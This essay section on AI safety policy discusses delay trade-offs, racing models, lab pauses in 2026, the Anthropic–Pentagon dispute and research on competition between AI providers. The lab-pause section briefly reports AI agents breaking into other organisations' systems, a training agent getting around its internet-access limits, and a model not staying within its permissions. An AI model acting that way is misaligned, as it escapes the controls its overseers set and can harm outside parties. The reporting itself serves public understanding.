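Accelerationists also object that caution kills people, because better AI could bring cures sooner. Suppose advanced AI would eventually prevent a third of the roughly 60 million deaths each year, so that each year of delay means 20 million more deaths. With about 8 billion people alive, lowering the chance of human extinction by one percentage point saves 80 million lives on average. By this rough calculation, a one-year delay saves more lives than it loses if it lowers that chance by more than a quarter of a percentage point, and a ten-year delay does so if it lowers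 it by more than 2.5 points.

So both sides could be right about different delays. A short pause would be well worth it if researchers solved an important problem, but a long one in which they learned little would be disastrous. Accelerationists think a long, unproductive pause is more likely, because aeroplanes and anaesthesia became safer mostly through use. However, nobody could learn from a failure that caused human extinction.

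Safety-first advocates can reply that a ban on superintelligence would leave ordinary medical AI alone. But getting a treatment to patients takes trials, factories and hospitals as well as drug discovery, and an AI that could speed up all of these would have to be very general, which is what makes it worrying. Some people also count the generations who would never be born if humanity went extinct, which makes almost any reduction in that risk worth a long delay. Accelerationists answer that nobody can predict the effects of a policy that far ahead.

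### Could safety measures make the disaster worse?

Another objection, which the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne make in *AI Safety*, is that safety measures may themselves increase the danger, even if AI really does threaten human existence. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall, so giving it to her may mean that she dies instead of breaking a few bones.

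Their argument about AI has four premises:

- A safety failure will certainly happen. They define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
- The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
- Safety measures raise the level of power we should expect AI to have reached at that first failure.
- If you expect an action to make things go worse, you shouldn't take it.

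If all four are true, nobody should provide the safety measures. The argument doesn't apply to sterilising surgical instruments, because sterilised instruments don't become more dangerous over time.

A numerical example shows how much depends on the premise that failure is certain. Suppose a first failure would kill 10,000 people if it happened this year, 20,000 next year, 40,000 the year after and 80,000 in the fourth year. In each of the first three years, a system that has not yet failed has a 50% chance of failing without safety measures and a 10% chance with them. In one version, researchers solve the problem after three years and the danger ends. In the other, they never solve it, and any system that has lasted three years fails in the fourth.

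| | Expected deaths in the first failure if researchers solve the problem | Expected deaths in the first failure if they never do |
|---|---|---|
| Without safety measures | 15,000 | 25,000 |
| With safety measures | 6,040 | 64,360 |

The same measures save lives in one version and lead to more deaths in the other. With these numbers, they are worthwhile if the chance of failure in the fourth year is below about 19%. Failure therefore doesn't have to be certain for the argument to hold, and its critics can accept some risk.

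Cappelen and colleagues expect optimists to reply that safety can improve faster than danger grows, and they raise three difficulties for this reply. Safety measures depend on fallible people and devices, such as regulators and off-switches, which limits their reliability. Near-perfect safety also requires much more precision than destruction does. And if AI helps defenders and attackers equally on average, the attackers will still be ahead some of the time, and one such moment may be enough for them to succeed. These are good reasons to doubt that safety work will succeed, but they don't show that it must fail, because an unreliable safeguard may last long enough if the dangerous period is short.

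Another reply is that safety measures could limit the damage from a failure, as a net softens a climber's fall. The philosophers accept ordinary precautions, such as developing antivirals against a virus that an AI system might spread. But they doubt that anyone could soften a final catastrophe, and they warn that measures which also postpone failures raise the same problem as the chalk. They allow that some measures might be worthwhile if they work like handles fixed to the cliff, which the climber could use both to avoid a fall and to slow one.

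The argument is weakest where it considers only the first failure. A climber with a broken ankle goes home, but AI companies might carry on after an accident that killed 10,000 people. Then the accident would add 10,000 deaths without preventing any later ones. Cappelen and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a terrorist plans to destroy a village, then a town, then a city, and only the village can be saved. Saving the village makes the first attack larger, but it is obviously the right thing to do. They answer that the future of AI is less certain than the terrorist's plan, and that a small disaster might lead people to prevent a larger one, but they agree that such cases need careful weighing.

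The argument mostly counts against the strategy of leading by example. The philosophers note that AI that seems safe will attract more funding, which speeds up the development of dangerous AI. A careful laboratory has to make its models seem safe in order to sell them. The argument also gives little support to accelerationists, since developing AI faster makes it more powerful by the time it fails. The philosophers mention bans on some research and limits on hardware as possible consequences, so their position is closer to Yudkowsky's than to Verdon's.

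### Did the promises of 2026 hold?

Anthropic's original policy included a pledge to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. The pledge was voluntary and bound no other laboratory. In February 2026, Semafor reported that a rewritten policy had dropped it, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies on published safety plans and risk reports instead. The change follows from the strategy of leading by example, because other laboratories would soon stop following one that paused alone. But it also removes the commitment to pause in a close race, when rivals are most tempted to cut corners.

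Six months later, both leading laboratories did stop some of their work, after AI agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for models it was preparing to deploy. It also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

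OpenAI went further in September, when an agent in training got around limits on its internet access. The company paused other training and tool use for its most capable models and, according to the Associated Press, said it would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards. Days later, Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions.

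These decisions are evidence that laboratories will sometimes make sacrifices for safety, since shelving a finished model costs money. But no outsider could have compelled any of these pauses, and each company judged for itself when it was safe to continue. The pauses also came after the accidents. Responding this way works best when early failures are small enough to learn from, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect that this won't be true of superintelligence.

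In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei called for outside evaluators inside laboratories, an industry agreement on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. The essay did not commit any laboratory to slowing down. Coordination is the difficult part, because a laboratory that won't pause alone needs its rivals to pause too.

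The White House accord of 29 September had more signatories but no more legal force. Donald Trump signed it with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but NDTV Profit reported that it is voluntary, so a company that ignored it would risk embarrassment but not a fine.

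The European Union's AI Act binds companies whether or not they have promised to obey it. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to enforce the Act's duties on developers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate models and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents. But the EU has postponed the Act's separate duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, some until December 2027 and others until August 2028. The power to fine developers is the strongest of the year's measures on paper, but the Commission has had it for only a few months, so it is too early to tell whether it will be used against a large company.

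### What if the government wants fewer limits?

In 2026 the American government punished a company for keeping limits on the use of its AI. Supporters of government leadership usually imagine the opposite, with officials restraining reckless companies. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the dispute. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to 200 million dollars. That autumn the Pentagon told the company to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its bans on the mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

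In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) gave different reasons for the two bans. He thought fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence, but that today's AI was too unreliable and would endanger soldiers as well as civilians. This is partly a concern about user alignment, since such a weapon might not do what the army wanted. His concern about surveillance was one of public alignment, since the danger is that the system would do exactly what its user wanted. The government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

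Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said other vendors had never raised them and would never hold "veto power" over the department. Hegseth had a point about democracy, which the 2023 pause letter had also made. Amodei accepted that military decisions belong to the government and offered to help it switch to another supplier.

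Instead of switching to another company, Hegseth gave Anthropic until five o'clock on 27 February to accept his terms. If it refused, he would declare it a "supply chain risk", or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei pointed out that the first threat treated Claude as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential. Anthropic refused. More than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth then banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military.

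The dispute showed how little a laboratory's limits can do by themselves. Anthropic's bans were contract terms. It had no technical means of enforcing them on the Pentagon and could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude. Anthropic held to its restrictions, but they do not bind a customer that moves to another supplier. If Hegseth was right about the other vendors, the race to the top had not led any of them to adopt the same limits. Still, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a brief supporting Anthropic that employees of its rivals OpenAI and Google filed in a personal capacity.

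Anthropic had to sue in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond. The judge also found that Hegseth had exceeded his authority under the law at issue. She did not believe that officials feared sabotage, since they had kept negotiating with Anthropic after the ban and were discussing work with its newer model, Mythos.

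On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's decision under the other law by two votes to one. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority held that this law covers risks from "any person", including a supplier with no hostile intent. It also concluded that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public advocacy. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency. The dissenting judge thought the law required malicious intent.

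The ruling could affect other suppliers that keep some control over their products. In *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether the government could now treat a cloud company as a security risk for threatening to cut off service over unpaid bills. A laboratory that trains its models to refuse certain requests has similar reason to worry. The case supports Verdon's call for a "separation of AI and state", but a court gave Anthropic what protection it has, and competition among AI vendors made the company easier to replace.

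Both rulings were in force in late November 2026, so the Pentagon could exclude Anthropic from its own contracts, but the California court's injunction blocked the broader ban. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought it would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

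## Do competing developers spend less on safety?

Anthropic no longer promises to pause when its rivals are close, presumably because a laboratory that slows down for safety may lose to one that doesn't. Researchers have built mathematical models to work out when this is true. In some, competition makes developers reckless, but in another it makes firms spend more on safety than they would if they could agree on a budget. The models differ mostly in what the winner gets and whether being careful slows a developer down.

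### A race to be first

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman imagine several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions do not affect that risk.

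A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a working AI and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival builds a working AI, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by a gap D. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can catch up only by lowering its own safety to s − D. Winning that way is worth s − D to the second team, since that is the chance that its AI would work. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The second team therefore has no reason to catch up as long as

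s − D ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ D/e.

The leader can win with a safety level of up to D/e (or 1, if D/e is larger than 1), so it has no reason to choose a lower one.

With a gap of 0.3 and e = 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, so the chance of disaster is 70%. With e = 0.5, it chooses 0.6 and the chance falls to 40%. In the second case, the rival gains nothing by catching up, because it would have to lower its own safety to 0.3, and letting the leader win is also worth 0.3 to it (0.6 × 0.5). If the leader chose 0.8 instead, the rival could win with a safety level slightly below 0.5. This is better than the 0.4 it gets by losing, so it would cut its precautions and the leader would have to respond.

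The single firm in the earlier liability example neglected safety because it expected to pay for only part of the harm. A team in the race can accept a 70% chance of a disaster in which it would lose everything, because losing to its rival seems just as bad.

Enmity therefore depends on both how much a team dislikes its rivals and how bad it thinks a disaster would be. Suppose a team values its own success at 100, a rival's success at 0 and a disaster at −900. Compared with winning, losing the race is 100 worse and a disaster is 1,000 worse, so e is 0.1. If both teams feel this way, a leader with a gap of 0.3 can choose complete safety. This somewhat supports Verdon's view that self-interested companies won't destroy themselves, provided they believe the danger is real. But a start-up that would go bankrupt if it lost the race has little more to lose from an accident, so its e is close to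 1.

### More teams and more information

Each team's capability in the model is a random number between 0 and some maximum. The wider the range, the more capability matters compared with cutting corners, and the safer the race. The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated from the paper's formulas, when capabilities range from 0 to 2.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
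|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Adding teams makes the race more dangerous in every row. When capabilities are known, this is because the top two teams are usually closer in capability when five compete than when only two do. The average gap between them falls from 0.67 with two teams to 0.33 with five, and a smaller gap limits how much safety the leader can add without losing its lead.

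There is an exception when each team knows only its own capability, because then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many opponents. If capabilities range from 0 to 4 and e is 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five.

The table also shows that the race is safer when teams know less about their own and their rivals' capability. A team that knows a rival is just ahead can tell that a small cut in safety would win the race, but without that knowledge it can only guess. However, when skill matters little and enmity is low, the last two rows switch order, and it is safer for everyone's capability to be public than for each team to know only its own.

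This result suggests that published test scores, which show companies how close their competitors are, may encourage risk-taking. It is about capability, so it isn't an argument against letting auditors inspect a laboratory's precautions. Armstrong and colleagues put more weight on reducing enmity, for example by sharing discoveries or merging projects.

The model seems to count against Verdon's hope for many competing developers, but he also hopes that no developer will get far enough ahead to dominate the rest. If losing the race meant only having a slightly worse product in a world where everyone shared the benefits, e would be low. In the table, when capabilities are public, the risk is about the same for two teams with e = 1 (42%) as for five teams with e = 0.5 (45%). So the number of developers may matter less than how much of the benefit the winner keeps.

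In the model, developers race only once, there are no customers, courts or reputations, and safety always slows development. In a LessWrong discussion, *ai arms race*, one commenter thought some kinds of safety might be necessary for an AI to be effective in the real world. Another suggested adding a government regulator to the model.

The danger depends partly on how much precautions slow a team down. If they slowed teams half as much, a team's score would be c − s/2, and a rival would have to give up twice as much safety to close the same gap. The leader with a gap of 0.3 and e = 1 could then choose a safety level of 0.6 instead of 0.3. If precautions didn't slow teams at all, every team would choose complete safety. Research that reduces the slowdown can therefore reduce the danger even if the teams dislike each other as much as before.

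### Competing for customers

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models an ordinary market in which one provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot to serve customers. The chatbot saves the agencies money but sometimes causes accidents, for example by giving a traveller bad legal advice about a cancelled booking. The agency then loses some of its reputation or pays a penalty.

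First, the provider decides how much safety training to give its model. Each agency then negotiates a fee with the provider, decides how much extra training to pay for, and competes with the other agencies for customers. The provider's training helps every agency, while an agency's extra training helps only that agency but suits its needs better. More total training makes accidents rarer, but each additional training example helps less than the one before.

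An agency whose chatbot makes fewer mistakes has lower costs, so it can expand and take customers from other agencies. It counts those customers as a gain, although they have only moved within the industry. The race for customers therefore pushes safety up, and agencies spend more on it than would maximize the industry's total profit.

The next table applies Tsoy's formulas to agencies with fairly similar services (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1) in a market of fixed size. It assumes that doubling the training halves the cost of accidents, and that the provider does little, so the agencies pay for the last part of the training themselves. The amount that two competing agencies choose is set to 100.

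| Safety training behind each agency's chatbot | Two agencies | Five agencies |
|---|---|---|
| What competing agencies choose | 100 | 83 |
| What would be best for industry profit | 87 | 54 |
| What would be best for industry and consumers together | 115 | 86 |

Competition keeps safety above the level that would maximize industry profit, and the difference grows with the number of agencies. But as agencies are added, the training behind each chatbot falls from 100 to 83, because each agency sells less and earns less from preventing accidents. Tsoy's main result therefore doesn't imply that more competitors always means more safety.

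In this example, the agencies also choose less safety training than would be best once consumers are included. With more agencies or more similar services, they can choose more than the best amount. The bottom row counts what consumers gain from buying the service, but not the direct harm that accidents do to them. Tsoy adds that harm in an appendix and finds that it usually strengthens the case for safety training when training can prevent most of the harm.

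The provider's training helps every agency, but it bargains with each agency separately and gets only part of the benefit through its fees. Suppose it gets half, the agencies pay a subscription, and doubling its training makes the agencies' chatbots about 40% better trained. If the agencies still add their own training, the provider will do only about a quarter of the training that would be best for the industry. The agencies make up the difference, so their chatbots end up just as safe, but each agency pays separately for work the provider could have done once for all of them. When there are many agencies, the provider may do all the training itself, and then no agency makes up for what it leaves out.

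Tsoy also considers several kinds of regulation, assuming that the authorities can enforce them perfectly:

- A minimum safety level for the agencies' finished products raises safety if it is above what they would choose anyway. If it is too strict, they may stop using the model.
- A minimum for the provider's model also never lowers the total. The agencies may do less of their own training in response, but not by enough to cancel the provider's increase. A very strict minimum could drive the provider out of the market.
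- Larger fines for accidents lead to more safety spending but reduce profits, which may slow the adoption of AI.
- Subsidies for safety training can raise both safety and profits, but somebody has to pay for them. A subsidy to the provider could help with training that benefits everyone.

If the law only moves part of the agencies' existing liability to the provider, the provider raises its fees to cover the cost and everyone invests as before. New liability for the provider can increase safety spending. But if most accidents would happen however carefully the provider trained the model, the new liability mainly makes the business less profitable, and safety spending may even fall.

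### Why the two models disagree

In *Racing to the Precipice*, being careful slows a team down, and finishing second may be nearly as bad as a disaster. In Tsoy's market model, being careful saves an agency money, and an agency that finishes second still has customers. Developers in both models do whatever gives them an advantage over their rivals, so they skimp on safety in the first and spend on it in the second.

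Neither model covers the whole AI industry, and one company may face both situations. A frontier developer will probably please its customers by training its model to stop giving travellers bad advice. Spending three months checking whether the same model could help someone make a biological weapon would delay the release, and most customers wouldn't notice the difference. Competition could therefore make the company spend more on the first kind of safety and less on the second. This fits the earlier argument that customers reward user alignment more reliably than public alignment.

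Tsoy deliberately leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes that the AI is useful but not powerful enough for one agency to drive out the others. His main model also has only one provider, so it has no race between frontier developers. In an extension with several providers, competition lowers their fees but doesn't change their safety investment. However, the extension assumes that agencies can't easily switch providers, and no provider in it can win the whole market by releasing a model first.

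The same extension covers open models, which Verdon wants to encourage. Total safety investment stays the same if the agencies only use a free model to bargain for lower fees, but it is generally lower if they switch to it, because no provider then pays for additional training that would help all the agencies.

### When a rule would help

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) argues that a race can also be too cautious. In its model, developers go through many rounds of work before one of them wins a large final prize. Safe developers pay for precautions in each round, while unsafe developers work faster but may suffer a setback that destroys their earnings. Developers copy strategies that earn more.

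When the final prize is much larger than the earnings from each round, the model has two thresholds. Suppose unsafe developers work 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, and p is the chance of a setback for a developer that never takes precautions. If everyone is unsafe, they share the same prize as safe developers would but reach it in two-thirds of the time. Allowing for setbacks, unsafe developers earn an average of 1.5(1 − p) for every 1 that safe developers would earn over the same period. This is more than 1 if p is below about 33%, so below this threshold developers are better off if everyone takes the risk.

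The other threshold depends on which choice is better for a single developer. Suppose its rival is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. An unsafe developer gets the whole prize against a safe rival and half of it against an unsafe one, so it averages three-quarters. A safe developer gets half the prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one, so it averages one-quarter. Being unsafe is the better choice if 1.5 × 0.75 × (1 − p) is more than 0.25, which is true when p is below about 78%.

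When the risk of disaster from unsafe development is between 33% and 78%, developers would earn more if all of them were safe, but unsafe behaviour spreads anyway. Regulation helps in this range, which Han and colleagues call the dilemma zone. Above 78%, developers choose safety without being forced to, and below 33%, requiring safety makes them worse off.

For many disasters, a 33% chance would be far too high to leave alone. The calculation counts only the developers' own payoffs. The paper finds that its results hold if a setback also hurts the other developers in the race, but harm to bystanders would lower the first threshold. If each disaster also did outsiders harm equal to ten times the value of the prize, that threshold would fall from 33% to about 3%. The second would stay at 78%, because developers ignore harm to outsiders when making decisions, so the dilemma zone would run from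 about 3% to 78%. Accelerationists can use this model to argue against careless regulation, but only for risks that developers mostly bear themselves.

When the final prize is a long way off, the earnings from each round matter more, and safe developers usually do better. Some of them start out safe and then copy whatever their rival did in the previous round, so an unsafe rival soon loses its advantage. They can't respond this way in a one-off race because there is no next round. Even in long races, developers are sometimes more cautious than is good for them, and Han and colleagues think governments should then encourage risk-taking.

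A regulator often won't know which zone an industry is in. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), an overview of this research, reports that penalising every unsafe developer reduces unsafe behaviour in the dilemma zone but also discourages useful risk-taking outside it. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021), Han, Lenaerts and colleagues propose letting developers choose whether to promise to be safe, and punishing only those that break their promise. In their model of a short race, this improves the outcome in every scenario they consider.

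That proposal depends on the penalty, and the White House accord of September 2026 has no legal penalties. Even with penalties, someone must be able to tell whether a developer kept its promise.

### An experiment with real players

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited 471 people online, and 340 finished the experiment. The main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs.

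Each player ran an imaginary technology company and competed against one other player. In every round, each chose safe or unsafe development without knowing the other's choice. Safe development moved a company forward by 1 step and unsafe development by 1.5. If both players were safe, each earned 1 point for the round, and if both were unsafe, each earned 2. If only one was unsafe, that player earned 2.4 points and the other 0.6. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so the average race was expected to last nine rounds.

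The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared them. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback grew with the share of rounds in which the winner had been unsafe, reaching 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, if every round was unsafe.

Players had a strong incentive to make an occasional unsafe choice. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60%, two players who were always safe would earn 59 points each, while two who were always unsafe would average about 27. But a player who made a single unsafe choice against an always-safe opponent could win the whole prize with a setback risk of just under 7%, and would expect about 103 points.

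Players chose unsafe development 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was either 60% or 90%. The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that players' attitude to risk, measured in a separate gambling task, would influence how often they chose unsafe development. The results supported neither prediction.

The researchers added the 10% group after seeing how people behaved in the first two. The difference between 64% and 56% was statistically significant in a simple comparison, but the groups had different makeups. About 69% of the players in the 10% group were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group. Once the researchers adjusted for nationality and other personal characteristics, the difference was no longer significant.

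The opponent's behaviour better predicted what players did. In one analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had been unsafe in the previous round. This suggests that people become more reckless in response to a reckless opponent, as they do in some of Han's models. But the researchers looked for this pattern only after their original predictions had failed. In another analysis, which accounted for some pairs being more reckless overall, the link was weaker and narrowly missed statistical significance.

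The evidence that falling behind made players reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players in a pair had just chosen safe development, players who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development next, but this was statistically significant only when the analysis controlled for each player's first choice. In a simpler analysis, players who were ahead seemed slightly more likely to be unsafe, though not significantly so. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that these are associations and don't show that one choice caused the next.

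The experiment also can't show whether competition makes people less careful, because every player had a competitor. To find out, the researchers would need a comparison group who developed the same technology alone, or who competed for a smaller prize. (Han received funding for the research from the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, though the failed predictions show that the results didn't simply confirm what the researchers expected.)

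The players risked only their own earnings, so the experiment is weak evidence of how people treat risks to outsiders. They also played for a few pounds against an anonymous stranger and had no reputation to protect, unlike a company that expects to sell its next model to the same customers.

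## Can rivalry between AI models serve their users?

Competition may help users even if every AI company wants to steer them, as long as the companies want to steer them in different directions. Unlike Verdon's version of the market claim, this one doesn't require any company to offer an aligned model. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) prove this claim mathematically in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, but the proof relies on assumptions about companies and users that may not hold in practice.

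### Two biased advisers

Collina and colleagues imagine a doctor who uses AI models to choose treatments. Each model comes from a drug company that wants patients to recover but also wants to sell its own drug. A small example with invented numbers shows why rivalry between such companies can help.

Suppose an illness has two equally common forms. Drug A works better against one form and drug B against the other. The companies' models can tell the forms apart, but patients can't. The table shows the value of each treatment on a scale from 0 to 1.

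| Form of the illness | Treatment | Value to the patient | Value to the maker of A | Value to the maker of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A works better | Drug A | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| A works better | Drug B | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| B works better | Drug A | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| B works better | Drug B | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

Each company values its own drug at 0.3 more than the patient does and its rival's drug at 0.3 less. These biases cancel out, so the average of the two companies' values for each drug equals the patient's value.

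If the maker of drug A offered the only model, it would have the model recommend drug A to everybody. Patients would get 0.5 on average and the company 0.8. Suppose the maker of drug B offers a model too, and patients choose whichever model has given earlier patients better results. The maker of drug B gets only 0.2 while everybody uses its rival's model. It could instead offer a model that recommends drug B to everyone except a few of the patients who need drug A. Its patients would then average slightly more than 0.5, so everyone would switch to it, and the company would get almost 0.8. The maker of drug A could win them back by having its model give honest advice a little more often, and the companies would keep outdoing each other in this way.

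The companies stop changing their models only when both models recommend the right drug every time and patients get 0.6. Because the biases cancel out, the companies' two payoffs always add up to twice the patient's. If patients average less than 0.6, the payoffs add up to less than 1.2, so at least one company gets less than 0.6. That company could switch to honest advice, which would attract every patient and give it 0.6. Once both models are honest, neither company can gain by changing its own model, because patients would use the other one. This is a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which nobody gains by changing strategy alone.

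### The general result

In the general version, a user has to choose an action, and the best one depends on facts she doesn't know. Each company first commits to a conversation rule, which fixes how its model will respond to anything she might write. A company does roughly this when it finishes training a model and releases it. The user then learns how the models behave and decides how to use them. The companies care about which action she takes, and they gain nothing merely from her using their models.

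Let u(a, y) be the value to the user of action a when the facts are y, and let Uᵢ(a, y) be its value to company i. The theorems require that, for every a and y,

|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

The weights w₁ to wₖ can't be negative and must add up to 1. The constant c shifts all the values by the same amount, and ε is the largest error allowed. The user's goal must therefore lie in or near the convex hull of the companies' goals, which is the set of all their weighted averages. In the drug example, weights of one half satisfy the condition exactly, so ε is 0. The result holds even if nobody knows the weights.

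Collina and colleagues prove three main theorems. Each compares what the user gets in equilibrium with what she could get if a model were perfectly aligned with her:

- If she consults every model, and an aligned model could tell her enough to find her best action, she loses at most 2ε.
- If she tries out every model and then uses only the best one, she also loses at most 2ε, even if an aligned model couldn't lead her to her best action. The drug example works this way.
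- If she doesn't plan strategically, but honestly reports how good each action looks to her and usually picks the best-looking one, she can still come close to the best possible result. This requires a long conversation, and her own information must become less useful once she has the models' information.

By the paper's formulas, a user choosing between two actions would need a conversation of about 600 trillion rounds to be 99% sure that her estimates were within 0.1 of the values she would calculate with all the information. This is a worst case, and real conversations might need far fewer rounds, but the theorem gives such a user no practical guarantee.

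Consulting several biased sources isn't enough if they ignore each other. Collina and colleagues show this with a judge who hears from a prosecutor and a defence lawyer, both of whom know the truth. Suppose 200 of 300 defendants are guilty. Without more information, the judge would convict everyone, so a prosecutor who ignores the defence has no reason to reveal anything. The defence lawyer vouches for all 100 innocent defendants and 100 of the guilty ones. Each of these 200 people is equally likely to be guilty or innocent, so the judge acquits them all, and half of the guilty go free. The condition holds here, since the two lawyers' goals combine to give exactly the judge's goal, but only a prosecutor who responds to the defence would point out which defendants are guilty.

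The theorems also require users to know how good each model's advice is on average and to draw the right conclusions from it. A patient can't judge the advice this way if she never finds out whether the other drug would have worked better, which is the problem with credence goods. The companies must also stick to the conversation rules they chose. Collina and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may fit less well as AI systems start to change from one conversation to the next.

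### A bias that every company shares

Now suppose patients can also take no drug. This option is worth 0.7 to all of them, because the illness usually clears up by itself, but only 0.3 to each company. Both companies value the better drug at 0.3 or more, so no weighted average of their values ranks "no drug" above it. The patient's goal therefore lies outside the convex hull. The smallest possible ε is 0.2, so the theorem guarantees patients only 0.3 (0.7 minus 0.4), less than they would get from the worse drug.

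Rivalry can still help patients even when the condition fails. The maker of drug A gets 0.3 whether patients who need drug B take that drug or nothing, but the patients do better with nothing. By recommending nothing to most of them, the company can improve its patients' results and still push drug A on the rest. Its rival can do the same with the patients who need drug A. With these numbers, the companies would keep outdoing each other's results until nobody took a drug.

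But suppose "no drug" is worth 0 to both companies, since neither would sell anything. Both can then settle on an honest comparison of the two drugs that leaves out the option of taking neither. Patients get 0.6 instead of the 0.7 they could have had. A company that told patients about this option would attract all of them but lose its sales, so neither company does.

AI companies may share interests of this kind. For instance, they all earn more when people rely on AI more. If a user would be better off asking a friend or doing the work herself, perhaps no company gains by having its model tell her so.

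### Testing the condition

Collina and colleagues tested whether a weighted average of imperfect models can match a user's goal better than any single model does. They had GPT-4.1 mini, an OpenAI model, score 1,000 moral scenarios from a collection called ETHICS as an ordinary person with common sense would, and they treated these scores as the user's goal. They then generated 100 rewordings of the instruction, and the same model scored the scenarios again under each one. The best weighted average of the 100 versions had an error about 52% lower than the best single version. (The error here is the average squared difference from the user's scores.)

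A similar test used film ratings from the MovieLens database, and the target was the average rating that real people gave each film. The best weighted average cut the error by about 71%, but a plain average did worse than the best single version. Replacing the rewordings with versions of six distinct characters gave similar results. The characters included a utilitarian philosopher and a legal analyst for the moral scenarios, and an action fan and a comedy fan for the films.

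Collina and colleagues ran a more realistic test with OpinionQA, a set of American opinion surveys that nine language models have also answered. They picked 50 respondents at random from each of several surveys and tried to reproduce each person's answers. The best combination of models consistently came closer than the best single model, and adding models generally helped.

These results are encouraging, but they leave the main question open. The 100 versions in the first two tests are a single model with different instructions, so they reveal little about companies with different commercial interests. The tests also measure the average error, while the formula limits the largest one. A weighted average that is right about most scenarios may be badly wrong about the one a user faces. (The proof can manage with a weaker condition that covers only the outcomes that would occur in equilibrium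 or with the best possible advice.)

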